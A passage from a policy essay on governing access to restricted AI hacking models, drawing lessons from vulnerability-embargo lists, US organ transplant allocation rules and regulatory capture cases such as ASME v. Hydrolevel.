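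A court order against the body itself could hurt everyone. If the order stopped it from admitting members for 12 weeks, the length of time AFRINIC's accounts were frozen, the body would lose nearly half of a 26-week head start. Some of its rejected applicants would also be far richer than Cloud Innovation. The body could require arbitration with a short deadline, save enough to pay for a long case, and keep directors in office until members replaced them. It could also arrange for the developers to keep existing members' accounts open if a court halted its work, but the developers would then be back in control of access until the case ended.

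## Early-warning lists for software flaws: who is told first

Early-warning lists are the closest precedent for an access programme. Software makers share news of unrepaired flaws with chosen outsiders, who use it to protect their own users before attackers find out. This information is far more dangerous in the wrong hands than a domain name or an internet address.

### How an embargo works

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, because publishing it immediately would tell attackers and defenders at the same time. The finder and the maintainers then choose a publication date together, and the period until that date is called the embargo. When it ends, the maintainers publish their fix with a description of the flaw.

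Maintainers often don't supply users directly. Most people who run Linux, for example, get it as part of a distribution such as Debian or Red Hat, which combines it with other programs. If the Linux developers published a fix before the distributions had it ready, attackers could study it and attack users who had no update to install. An early-warning list gives the distributions a few days to prepare.

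People who are not on the list bear most of the risk. Their suppliers don't know there is a flaw to fix, and an attacker who has also found it can use it until the embargo ends. Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify when it is short and attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own.

### Three admission rules

The linux-distros list serves Linux distributions. The Xen Project's list mainly serves hosting companies, because Xen lets one physical computer run many separate virtual machines. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) serves companies that make security products. The table draws on Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, Xen Project's *Security policy* and Microsoft's partner guide.

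| | linux-distros | Xen | MAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on applicants | The list's administrator, after public discussion | The project's security team, on a public mailing list | Microsoft |
| Usual warning | At most 14 days, preferably under 7 | Two working weeks | Six hours to five days |
| Can members protect systems before publication? | Only essential infrastructure, in rare cases | Usually, with permission | Yes, that is the purpose |

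Openwall, the security project that hosts linux-distros, publishes nine criteria for joining. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's record of fixing security flaws within ten days of their becoming public. A distribution that only rebuilds another one must show why an early warning would help it. Someone already on the list, or long active in the public security community, must vouch for the applicant. These criteria mostly test whether an applicant could make good use of a few days' notice. None concerns how many people depend on the applicant, whereas Anthropic has estimated that attacks on its partners could affect 100 million people.

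Members may use an early warning only to fix the flaw, and may share it only with colleagues who need to work on the fix, not with customers. They also share the work of running the list. A member that leaks must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate and report how far the leak went. The policy names no penalty for a leak, which probably makes members more willing to admit one.

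The administrator, who goes by the name Solar Designer, decides on applications but has to give reasons in public. Openwall (2017) also put the criteria out for comment in June 2017. In 2014, the administrator admitted Amazon, for its own version of Linux, and turned down a lesser-known distribution called Qlustar. Qlustar's representative, Roland (2014), replied in *Request for linux-distros list membership* that he could "definitely live with" the decision and thanked the administrator for his "fair reasoning". A legitimate allocator should be able to get that response from applicants it rejects. However, this is only one polite email, and its writer might have had to apply to the same person again.

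### How Xen rewrote its rules

Xen's present rules came out of a 2012 dispute, mainly over how long to keep a flaw secret. On 17 April, the project's security team warned the list's members about a serious flaw and set publication for 1 May. One member wanted more time, and the team refused. According to the team's report to the Xen community, *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217* (Jackson, 2012), the member then asked for a conference call and a poll of members, exaggerated the support it had, and put pressure on the employers of some of the security team. Thirteen hours before the planned publication, it contacted the employer of the person who had found the flaw. The finder then asked for a delay, and the team gave in with less than four hours to go, because its rules let the finder set the date.

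Publication came six weeks late, on 12 June. Outsiders had begun asking about rumours by 3 May, and members with fixes ready had to hold them back. But the delay gave the team time to discover that its original fix was incomplete and replace it. There was also a reasonable case for more time, since the finder had learned in late April that the flaw affected a widely used commercial operating system.

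Several members thought they should set the dates. George Dunlap, who worked on Xen at the software company Citrix, objected that a delay benefits the few organisations on the list at the expense of the many outside it, so members would find it too easy to vote for their own convenience. Jan Beulich of the Linux company SUSE suggested that software makers vote and hosting companies only observe. Dunlap could accept this because nearly all the software makers could join the list and they had customers to protect. Ian Campbell, another participant, wanted members to have no authority at all, since early news was already a privilege. An access body whose members voted on admissions would have the problem Dunlap described.

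Company size was a less important issue in 2012, but it led to the bigger reform. The security team had told a public cloud provider that it seemed too small to qualify for the list. Few people wanted to abolish the list, and in a community poll that August, 17 of 33 voters rated that option "terrible", according to Xen Project's *Disclosure process poll results*. In May 2013 the project's senior developers, called committers, voted unanimously to open the list to hosting companies and software makers of any size, according to Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*.

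The Xen project now asks whether a company offers a genuine service to the public. Even a free project with two or three developers who each work a few hours a week is very likely to be admitted to the early-warning list. Organisations that only use Xen themselves need about 300,000 virtual machines to qualify. Applicants must post links proving their case, and the team is not allowed to accept an incomplete application. A rejected applicant can appeal through the project's ordinary governance process. The project publishes its members' names and promises to disclose any controversial private decision once the embargo is over.

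Small companies did not join immediately after the rule changed. The project's change log shows one new member in the 16 months after the vote, then 27 in the six days from 26 September to 1 October 2014. A body that widens its membership rules may also have to tell newly eligible companies that they can join.

In February 2015 the Xen Project clarified whether hosting companies could fix their own servers during an embargo, and its policy now usually allows this. Beulich had warned in 2012 that early repairs would give some companies an unfair advantage. Early repairs do give an advantage, but it is easier to defend now that any genuine host can join the list. The project took until January 2026 to deal with the lobbying, when it gave its security team control over late changes to a publication date so that members would have no reason to pressure whoever found the flaw.

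### Microsoft and its Chinese partners

Microsoft launched its Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008, and it has about 100 partners. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday a month. Partners get technical details of the flaws beforehand and use them to write protections that block attacks on customers who have not yet installed the fix. They may not sell attack tools. After each release they must report on the protections they built, and those that fall short risk suspension and possibly expulsion. Microsoft reserves the right to decide membership "in its sole discretion", almost exactly the phrase Anthropic uses about withdrawing access to its models.

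In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPtech, from its early-warning programme, MAPP, for leaking code that demonstrated a flaw, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). A more serious case came in July 2025, when attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft had notified MAPP partners of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to teiss. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reports that Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought a leak by a partner was the most likely explanation.

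The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. Beijing denied involvement, and in August Microsoft gave no findings and mentioned "multiple working theories", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). The company still stopped sending demonstration code to several Chinese partners.

Under the general rule now in Microsoft's partner guide, partners in countries that oblige companies to report flaws get six hours' notice and no demonstration code, while other partners get at least 24 hours. This is better than a rule based on nationality, because a company that must report flaws to its government cannot promise to keep them secret, however honest its staff. But the company cannot change the law, so good conduct will not earn it more notice. An access body that copied the rule would have to ask what every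 applicant's government, including the American one, can demand.

Xen's policy has no such rule. Its member list includes the Chinese companies Huawei, Alibaba and Qihoo 360. Microsoft removed Qihoo from MAPP after the United States put the company on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies subject to trade restrictions.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Google's security researchers told a few large technology companies about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of nearly all modern computers. The notice started a 90-day countdown to publication, but the companies agreed to wait until 9 January 2018, according to AppleInsider. Outside experts noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for something serious, and the companies published on 3 January instead, SecurityWeek reported. The embargo lasted at least six months, more than 13 times as long as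 the linux-distros mailing list allows.

Intel did not tell US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws until 3 January. Intel said this was because no hackers had exploited them, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. That is a poor reason, because agencies need the warning before an attack.

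At a Senate hearing in July 2018, the committee's chairman, John Thune, complained that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers had known about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws before the public did. Art Manion of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, called the response "reasonably successful" but thought it could have included more suppliers and the federal government. MeriTalk reported both remarks. Thune hoped the industry would improve without a law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

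Smaller cloud companies had a strong complaint, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all knew early. Smaller rivals outside the group could not start repairs until January, when attackers could read the same announcement. According to Defense Daily, leaders of a House committee wrote that fewer than ten companies had been in the first group, and that it was "reasonable to assume" the embargo had hurt others. They inferred this from how many companies had been left out, but it is hard to see how a small host could have avoided a disadvantage.

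### Large lists and long secrets

Keeping small companies out looks like the price of secrecy, but the length of an embargo matters just as much as the number of members. Suppose each member has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking in any given week. Then the chance of at least one leak is:

- 10 members for 30 weeks: 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%
- 75 members for 2 weeks: 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%

The first line resembles the handling of Meltdown and Spectre, and the second resembles Xen's list, which has about 75 members. The larger group is safer because it keeps the secret for much less time. The leak rate is invented, and small hosts may be more careless than Google, although Google also has many more employees who could leak the secret. The small hosts would have to be more than twice as likely to leak for the shorter embargo to be riskier. A more serious objection to short embargoes is that processor fixes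 can take longer than two weeks.

An access body cannot keep its period of secrecy short, because the model stays dangerous until open-weight models catch up. At the same leak rate, 50 members over 26 weeks would have a 73 per cent chance of at least one leak, and 200 members would have a more than 99 per cent chance. So an access body needs members that are much less likely to leak, or a way to limit the damage when one does. It can limit the damage more easily than an early-warning list can, because a developer can cancel a stolen access key within minutes, while nobody can make a leaked flaw secret again. But a leaked warning usually exposes one flaw, and someone with a stolen key might find many before the developer notices.

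### Embargoes in 2026

AI has increased the traffic on these lists. Members of linux-distros received 91 reports in the first seven months of 2026 (Openwall, 2026), compared with 44 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). The median embargo hardly changed, lasting 7.0 days in the first seven months of 2025 and 6.7 days from January to October 2026. But in nine of those ten months in 2026, the longest embargo of the month exceeded the 14-day limit, sometimes by weeks, although some of these flaws had become public elsewhere much earlier.

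In May, two embargoes planned for about five days ended within four hours. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how one embargo collapsed that spring. A researcher posted a Linux fix openly but told only a closed list why it mattered. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its importance and published it.

By then maintainers were already debating whether to abandon embargoes. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote on behalf of large open-source projects that the flood of reports was causing accidental leaks and that developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services to get help with fixes. Publishing reports immediately would also let more people share the work. Stanley included his colleagues' counterarguments that some AI companies promise to keep customers' data separate, that new data takes about six months to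 reach a public model, and that searching with these models is slow and expensive. He decided to keep using embargoes, but only where necessary.

Willy Tarreau, a long-time Linux developer, went further, arguing in the same thread that embargoes "now play against security" because anyone determined enough can find the same flaw by running a small model several times (Tarreau, 2026). He had started publishing fixes immediately and leaving unneeded details out of the descriptions. Yves-Alexis Perez objected, in a message that Greg KH (2026) was answering, that leaving out details also hides security fixes from the people who build on Linux, who already miss some of them. Public fixes with vague descriptions may therefore leave honest distributors worse informed than an attacker who uses AI to read every change.

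On 6 May Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating any security flaw found by AI as public, and the project adopted the rule. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* explains that several researchers tend to report the same AI-found flaw at about the same time, often on the same day. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) noted that the maintainers of three widely used programs for looking up internet names seemed to agree. For other flaws, the Linux team will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

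Companies that sell software feel the same pressure. Microsoft recently fixed 974 flaws in one monthly release, its largest ever, according to CyberScoop. A MAPP partner given details of all of them six hours ahead would have 22 seconds for each. Childs, who had suspected the SharePoint leak, noted that attacks had not yet risen along with the number of flaws found. This is weak evidence against Tarreau, since attackers should already be exploiting more flaws if small models make them so easy to find. Attackers may just be slower to change their methods.

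The Linux rule makes no exception for flaws found with a restricted model such as Mythos, although its rationale applies best to models that anyone can use. If ordinary models do find the same flaws on the same day, a place in an access programme is worth less than the companies suggest. It may still be valuable for building and testing exploits, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of its predecessor. The Linux project makes a similar distinction, treating an AI-found flaw as public but asking the finder to keep the code that triggers it private and give it only to maintainers who ask. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers likewise set stricter conditions for writing exploits than for defensive work.

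## Organ transplants: a private body allocating under public law

The American transplant system rations organs, and patients who wait too long die. About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant at any time, most of them for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 last year, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Under federal law, a private body decides the order in which patients receive organ offers, and both the health department and the courts can make it reconsider.

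### Who makes the rules

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 requires the health department to appoint a private nonprofit, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), to keep the national waiting list and allocate donated organs fairly. For almost forty years one contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), held that role. According to McDermott+ (2024), the network's Board has members from every part of the transplant community, including hospitals, transplant recipients and procurement organisations, which are nonprofits that each recover organs from deceased donors in one part of the country. Committees of specialists draft the rules for each organ. Elected transplant recipients also sit on the lung committee, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group.

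The Final Rule, a 1999 regulation, requires the Board to let any interested party comment on a proposed rule and to take the comments into account. It also lets anyone send the health secretary a "critical comment" on how the network does its job, and the secretary can order a change. A hospital can ask a review board to give a particular patient extra priority.

The network's rules do not by themselves bind hospitals. The Board can ask the secretary to make a rule enforceable, and a hospital that then broke it could lose its place in Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in *Callahan v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2019) that the Board had never asked, because "voluntary compliance has been excellent".

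### One formula, two patients

When an organ becomes available, the procurement organisation enters its details and a computer lists the matching patients in order of priority. The first patient's hospital must quickly accept the organ or pass. If it passes, the offer moves down the list. Since March 2023 a score out of 100 has set the order for lungs. The network published the design in a briefing paper, OPTN (2021), more than a year before it took effect. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them on 7 May 2026.

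| Component | What earns points | 2023 maximum | 2026 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Outcome | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biology | A blood type, antibodies or a height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.2 |
| Access | Being under 18, or having once donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
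| Distance | A hospital close to the donor's | 10 | 15 |

Urgency depends on *d*, the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Under the 2023 weights:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24

A patient who can expect to live the whole year gets no points. One who can expect to live half of it gets 25 × (5 − 1) ÷ 24, or about 4.2 points, and only a patient close to death gets nearly 25. The outcome points are 25 times the share of the five years after the operation that the patient can expect to live.

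Suppose two adults match the same donor. Ruth would probably live half a year without new lungs and three of the next five years with them. She has blood type O, which rules out most donors, and her hospital is 600 nautical miles away. Daniel would probably survive the next year without a transplant and live four of the five years after one. He has blood type A, and his hospital is 50 miles away. Neither gets points for anything else.

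| | Ruth, 2023 | Daniel, 2023 | Ruth, 2026 | Daniel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.2 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Outcome | 15.0 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 8.1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| **Total** | **32.3** | **30.1** | **32.6** | **33.9** |

Ruth gets the lungs under the 2023 weights and Daniel gets them under the 2026 weights, although nothing about either patient has changed. Their scores are deliberately close in this example, and most pairs of patients would probably keep their order. If Ruth were 17, her points for being a child would put her first under both sets of weights.

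Doctors can estimate how long each patient will live, but medicine cannot settle how much an extra year for Daniel should count against the risk that Ruth dies waiting. The network had to choose a weight, and it published the number. Ruth's family could point to the exact weight that kept her from getting the lungs, which no organisation that Anthropic left out in April could do for its own exclusion.

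### A lung across the river

Until November 2017, a donor's lungs went first to matching patients in the same donation service area, the territory of one procurement organisation. The 58 areas existed to show which hospitals each organisation worked with and ranged from 4,000 to 800,000 square miles. Miriam Holman, who was 21 and had a rare, rapidly fatal lung disease, was on an artificial lung in a New York intensive care unit. If a donor died less than four miles away in New Jersey, every matching patient in the New Jersey area would be offered the lungs before her, even those much healthier than she was. Glazier (2018), a member of the network's Board, tells the story in *The Lung Lawsuit*.

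Holman's lawyers sued the health department on 19 November. The next day the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2017) refused to suspend the rule but ordered an emergency review, and an appeals court then shortened the deadline to 24 November. That day the Board's executive committee voted unanimously to replace the service area with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. In a letter, HRSA (2017), the health department agency that supervises the network, accepted the circle as an interim rule and told the network to consult the public afterwards. The change took effect at 8 p.m. that day, according to UNOS's *Policy modification to lung distribution sequence* (2017).

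The network's last big change to kidney allocation had taken ten years, and some members of the transplant community criticised the Board for changing the lung rule in a week without the usual consultation. Glazier replies that a court would otherwise have ordered the change, and that a precedent for court-made rules would have damaged the field's ability to govern itself. UNOS's chief executive, Brian Shepard, gave much the same reason in *UNOS Lung Allocation Policy*. The Board changed the rule because a judge might have ruled the old boundary unlawful, though none had.

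The evidence suggests that Holman was right about the boundary. Pulmonary Hypertension News' *Patient’s Lawsuit Put Emphasis on ‘Urgency’ in Deciding Organ Transplants in US* describes a 2018 study in which a patient's location affected the chance of a transplant much more than the state of the patient's lungs. Later research reported by RT Magazine found that the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were three times less likely to die waiting under the 2023 score than before the 2017 change. Organ donations also rose over those years, so the new rules probably do not account for all of the improvement.

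### The liver case

The Board passed a new liver rule in December 2017 that reduced the role of the service areas but kept them. After Holman's success, a lawyer for liver patients sent the secretary a critical comment in May 2018, and a lawsuit followed in July. On 31 July HRSA told the network that it "has not justified and cannot justify" the boundaries, and gave it until December to adopt a rule without them.

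The network met the deadline but handled the consultation badly. It allowed about three weeks for comments on two options. At 11:10 p.m. on 1 November an analyst circulated a spreadsheet of 1,200 comments, which the judge later agreed was "virtually unreadable". The liver committee met at 8:30 the next morning. Its members never received 17 comments from major institutions. The committee voted 11 to 9 for the option that gave more priority to nearby patients. On 3 December the Board adopted the other option, "acuity circles", which offers a liver to the sickest patients within 500 nautical miles before offering it to moderately ill patients nearby.

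Fourteen transplant hospitals and four patients sued on 22 April 2019. The new rule took effect on 14 May, and a court suspended it three days later. The network went back to the old boundaries on 23 May, according to UNOS's *Pre-implementation notice* (2019). In September the Eleventh Circuit rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the secretary should have published the rule for a second round of comment. It sent their other claims back to the trial court and asked that court to consider whether UNOS was in effect acting as a federal agency.

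On 16 January 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ruled in *Callahan v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2020). The judge declined to decide "which policy is best" and instead considered whether the policymakers had acted arbitrarily or denied the plaintiffs due process, finding that they had not. The ruling cleared the way for acuity circles, though the judge also acknowledged the "profound issues and institutional disruption" that the handling of the change had caused.

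The hospitals lost their main argument, but in November 2021 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order to unseal UNOS's internal messages, which the law firm Crowell & Moring called embarrassing. Jones Day's *Coalition of hospitals and patients obtain Eleventh Circuit decision unsealing documents* (2021) finds signs of bad faith in them, but the firm is writing about its own case. Judicial review gave the transplant network's critics a kind of disclosure that critics of ICANN's address body and the CVE Board never got, but it was slow. The liver plaintiffs waited almost nine months for the 2020 ruling, longer than the head start a restricted AI model provides.

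### Organs out of sequence

A published ranking protects patients only if organs are offered in that order. In October 2025 HRSA reported that procurement organisations were increasingly offering organs out of sequence, passing over patients higher on the list. It noted that the rise coincided with the 2023 lung score. Under that score, the top candidates for one pair of lungs may be at many distant hospitals, which makes the lungs harder to place.

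On 20 November 2025 the Board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency change that raised the weight on distance to 15 points, which puts Daniel ahead of Ruth. The OPTN (2025) minutes record that the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with the change, partly because out-of-sequence offers were already falling towards their earlier level. But the committee had voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, for this version as the most responsible choice if the Board insisted on acting. Its modelling linked any weight above 15 to more deaths on the waiting list. Critics often say the committee unanimously opposed the change, which fairly describes its advice but leaves out the 9 to 0 vote.

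The Board also postponed public comment until after the decision. It was responding to an HRSA directive, according to its executive committee's minutes (OPTN, 2026). But the change did not take effect for more than five months. Neeraj Sinha argued on the network's comment page (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*) that the delay was evidence against an emergency. This is a strong point because in 2017 the network rewrote its lung rule and put it into operation on the same day.

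Seventeen patient groups had already asked in April 2026 for a reversal. RT Magazine reported that researchers from the Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University modelled the new weights and found that they affected nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority candidates and disadvantaged blood type O patients more than others. The rule expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently.

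Enforcement might have worked better than new weights. But the heaviest formal penalty, exclusion from Medicare and Medicaid, is far too severe for one misdirected lung, and it applies only to rules the secretary has made enforceable. In January 2026 the network was still working on an official definition of an "offer" and on ways to improve compliance, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The irrigators Ostrom studied faced small fines for small offences, and similar penalties might have helped the transplant network.

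### The end of the single contractor

Critics had long complained that the same people sat on the boards of the network and its contractor, UNOS, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Organ transplant network awards reach multiple contractors for first time*. UNOS's directors were therefore supervising UNOS. In September 2023 the president signed the Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act, which ended the single-contractor model. HRSA announced in August 2024 that the network's Board was now a separate corporation, and soon hired several firms to share the work, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *HRSA Modernizes Nation’s Organ Transplant System, Ends Current Contract Monopoly*. The network also held a special election for the new Board.

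The Board gained independence from UNOS but became more dependent on HRSA. Hospitals pay a fee for each patient they add to the list, and HRSA now collects it directly and holds the network's reserve fund. In February 2026, HRSA officials told the Board that committees could not hold ad hoc meetings outside established processes (minutes in OPTN, 2026). A board that cannot control its reserve or convene its committees freely will find it hard to refuse a directive. In its August update, HRSA promised to publish quarterly figures on what the fees pay for (HRSA, 2026). The fee rose by 22 per cent in October, to $1,268.

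The government has also become stricter with procurement organisations. In August 2026 the health department moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states, after reviews found patient safety failures that the organisation had not corrected in a year of supervision. It can appeal, and if it loses, the government will choose a successor by competition. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, warned that the change could disrupt organ donation in all four states. The Board has meanwhile tightened the rules on donation after a patient's heart stops. A 2025 draft required repeated neurological checks before doctors withdraw life support, and a pause whenever those involved disagree about going ahead with the donation.

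### Points for access to a model

Critics of the transplant network have challenged it through public comments, the secretary and the courts, and for decades most hospitals followed its rules even when some disliked them. Such acceptance is a large part of legitimacy, and the published formula and the routes of appeal probably helped to produce it. Giving patients seats helped less than one might hope, since the Board overrode the advice of a lung committee that included transplant recipients. Government intervention forced the network to correct a bad boundary in 2017, but in 2025 it pushed the Board to act against its own experts' advice.

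An access body could also publish a score, but it would need to test the arithmetic first. For example, each of the four invented applicants for two places could get up to 50 points for the number of people it serves and up to 50 for how much access would reduce risk. The leader on each measure would get all 50 points, and the others would get a proportional share.

| Applicant | Points for reach | Points for fall in risk | Total | People spared |
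|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud firm | 50.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 4 million |
| Water utility | 0.3 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 0.5 million |
| Hospital network abroad | 3.8 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 6 million |
| Open-source maintainer | 18.8 | 20.0 | 38.8 | 15 million |

The maintainer ranks last, although giving it access would spare by far the most people. Adding points favours an applicant that is extreme on one measure, but the number of people spared depends on the product of the two measures. The body could fix this by adding the logarithms of the measures, which ranks applicants in the same order as multiplying the measures themselves.

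An allocation score would be harder to defend for AI models than for lungs, because an applicant's account of its own risk is much easier to dispute than a blood type or a distance.

The larger difference is that a hacking model, unlike a transplanted lung, can be used to attack other people. The lung score has no points for trustworthiness and doesn't need them, so doctors can concentrate on need and benefit. The applicants who most need a hacking model may be the most dangerous to admit, since a hospital with two overworked security staff is both easy to attack and likely to lose its access keys. An access body would have to check each applicant's security before ranking anyone.

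Much of the discretion could then move into that check. Transplants already have this problem, because each hospital decides whom to put on the waiting list and the public score ranks only the patients they accept. A patient turned down by one hospital can try another, but a single access body would leave a rejected applicant with nowhere else to apply.

The network also distributes organs that Glazier describes as a national resource. A developer could withdraw its model, but neither UNOS nor a surgeon who disliked the liver rule could withdraw the livers. Congress gave the transplant network its authority in 1984, before the network wrote any of these formulas, and no access body has a comparable statute.

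## Capture: how members turn a shared body to their own ends

Hospitals and patients fought openly over the transplant network's rules, through comments, votes and lawsuits. A member can also quietly bend a shared body's rules by passing off a favour as a technical judgement. The best-documented example comes from a boiler safety committee.

### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a nonprofit that writes safety codes, largely through volunteers from industry and government. Because a boiler that runs low on water can explode, ASME's boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a rival, Hydrolevel, began selling a version that waited briefly before cutting off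 the fuel, because bubbling can make the water level look too low when there is enough. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, a longtime McDonnell & Miller customer.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), McDonnell & Miller then used its position in ASME to retaliate. One of its vice-presidents, John James, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an insurance executive. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a "no". Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

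ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin because he chaired the subcommittee. By treating his answer as "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the other members. It went out on ASME stationery, signed by an employee who had not checked it. The answer warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. But a device mounted high enough could wait and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

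Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee, which voted to confirm part of the original answer. In June 1972 the main committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not forbid time delays, but it added a warning that James had suggested. Customers still stayed away. ASME investigated in 1974 and cleared everyone. James's part in the letter came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

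The justices upheld ASME's liability by six to three. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority answered that the letter had done damage because it had ASME's reputation behind it, that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that accepting ignorance as a defence would give societies a reason not to supervise them.

Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. One fraudulent answer had exposed it to triple damages under antitrust law. The trial court awarded more than $7 million against ASME, which eventually settled for $4.75 million. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000. Powell was right that the wrong party paid the most. But the majority's prediction about incentives also held up, because ASME began publishing all its written interpretations and corrected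 a few after reviewing them.

### How a few members get their way

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. Suppose that shutting one security firm out of an access programme costs its two million customers $8 each, or $16 million in all, and earns its main rival $10 million. The customers lose more in total, but none of them would spend a day at a hearing to save $8, while the rival would send two lawyers. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to government in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit, often to keep out newcomers.

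A shared body also depends on its members for expertise. In 1973, after the Hydrolevel affair, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies". The executive said this influence was a planned strategy that had helped the company win more than 70 per cent of the market. An access body would need people who understand models that can hack, and most of them work for developers, security firms or governments. A body can also come to depend on its members for funding, which is why CISA warned of industry capture if companies paid for the CVE catalogue.

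A chair can often get a result without persuading anyone. Hardin did this by answering alone. A chair can also do it by choosing the order of votes. Suppose three equal blocs on an access body's board must decide whether to rank applicants by reach, by reduction in risk, or by the product of the two.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reach | Combined | Fall in risk |
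| Governments | Combined | Fall in risk | Reach |
| Civil society | Fall in risk | Reach | Combined |

In this invented example, the blocs vote two to one for reach over the combined measure, for the combined measure over fall in risk, and for fall in risk over reach. If the chair puts the combined measure against fall in risk and then puts the winner against reach, reach wins. Whichever rule enters last wins, so the chair can choose any of the three by setting the order. Many boards would not have such a cycle, but a body that lets its chair set the agenda alone will not know when it has one.

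Unpaid members also tire and miss meetings. If a board has four seats each for developers, users and civil society groups, the developers have a third of the votes. If the developers pay their representatives and the other members attend half the time, a typical meeting has four developers and four other members. The developers can then block anything that needs a majority, although no rule has changed.

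### Proving it

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a test for proving capture. A critic must say what the public interest required, and why, in a way that others can dispute. The critic must then show that policy moved away from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. People often allege capture merely because an industry likes a rule, which does not meet this test. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation at all, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. The remedy for weak capture is to repair the body rather than abolish it.

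The Hydrolevel case meets the test. The standard was the code's own purpose, Hardin's answer departed from it, and James's testimony and the memo about him showed the intent. But that evidence came out only through a Senate hearing and a lawsuit.

Capture is harder to judge when a company decides who gets access. To prove that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks captured the first round of Project Glasswing, a critic would have to show that other partners would have protected more people and that the two firms pushed for their places. Without published reasons for the selection, critics cannot prove this, and Anthropic cannot easily disprove it.

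In *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods argued that open procedure is necessary to resist capture but not enough. People outside the industry must also know how capture harms them, have allies with money and technical skill, and have a workable alternative to propose. Without that pressure, an open body can still be captured because only the industry turns up. This helps explain why objectors at ICANN could not save the .org price caps, while the later sale of .org failed after California's attorney general sided with the objectors.

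### Forty initiatives

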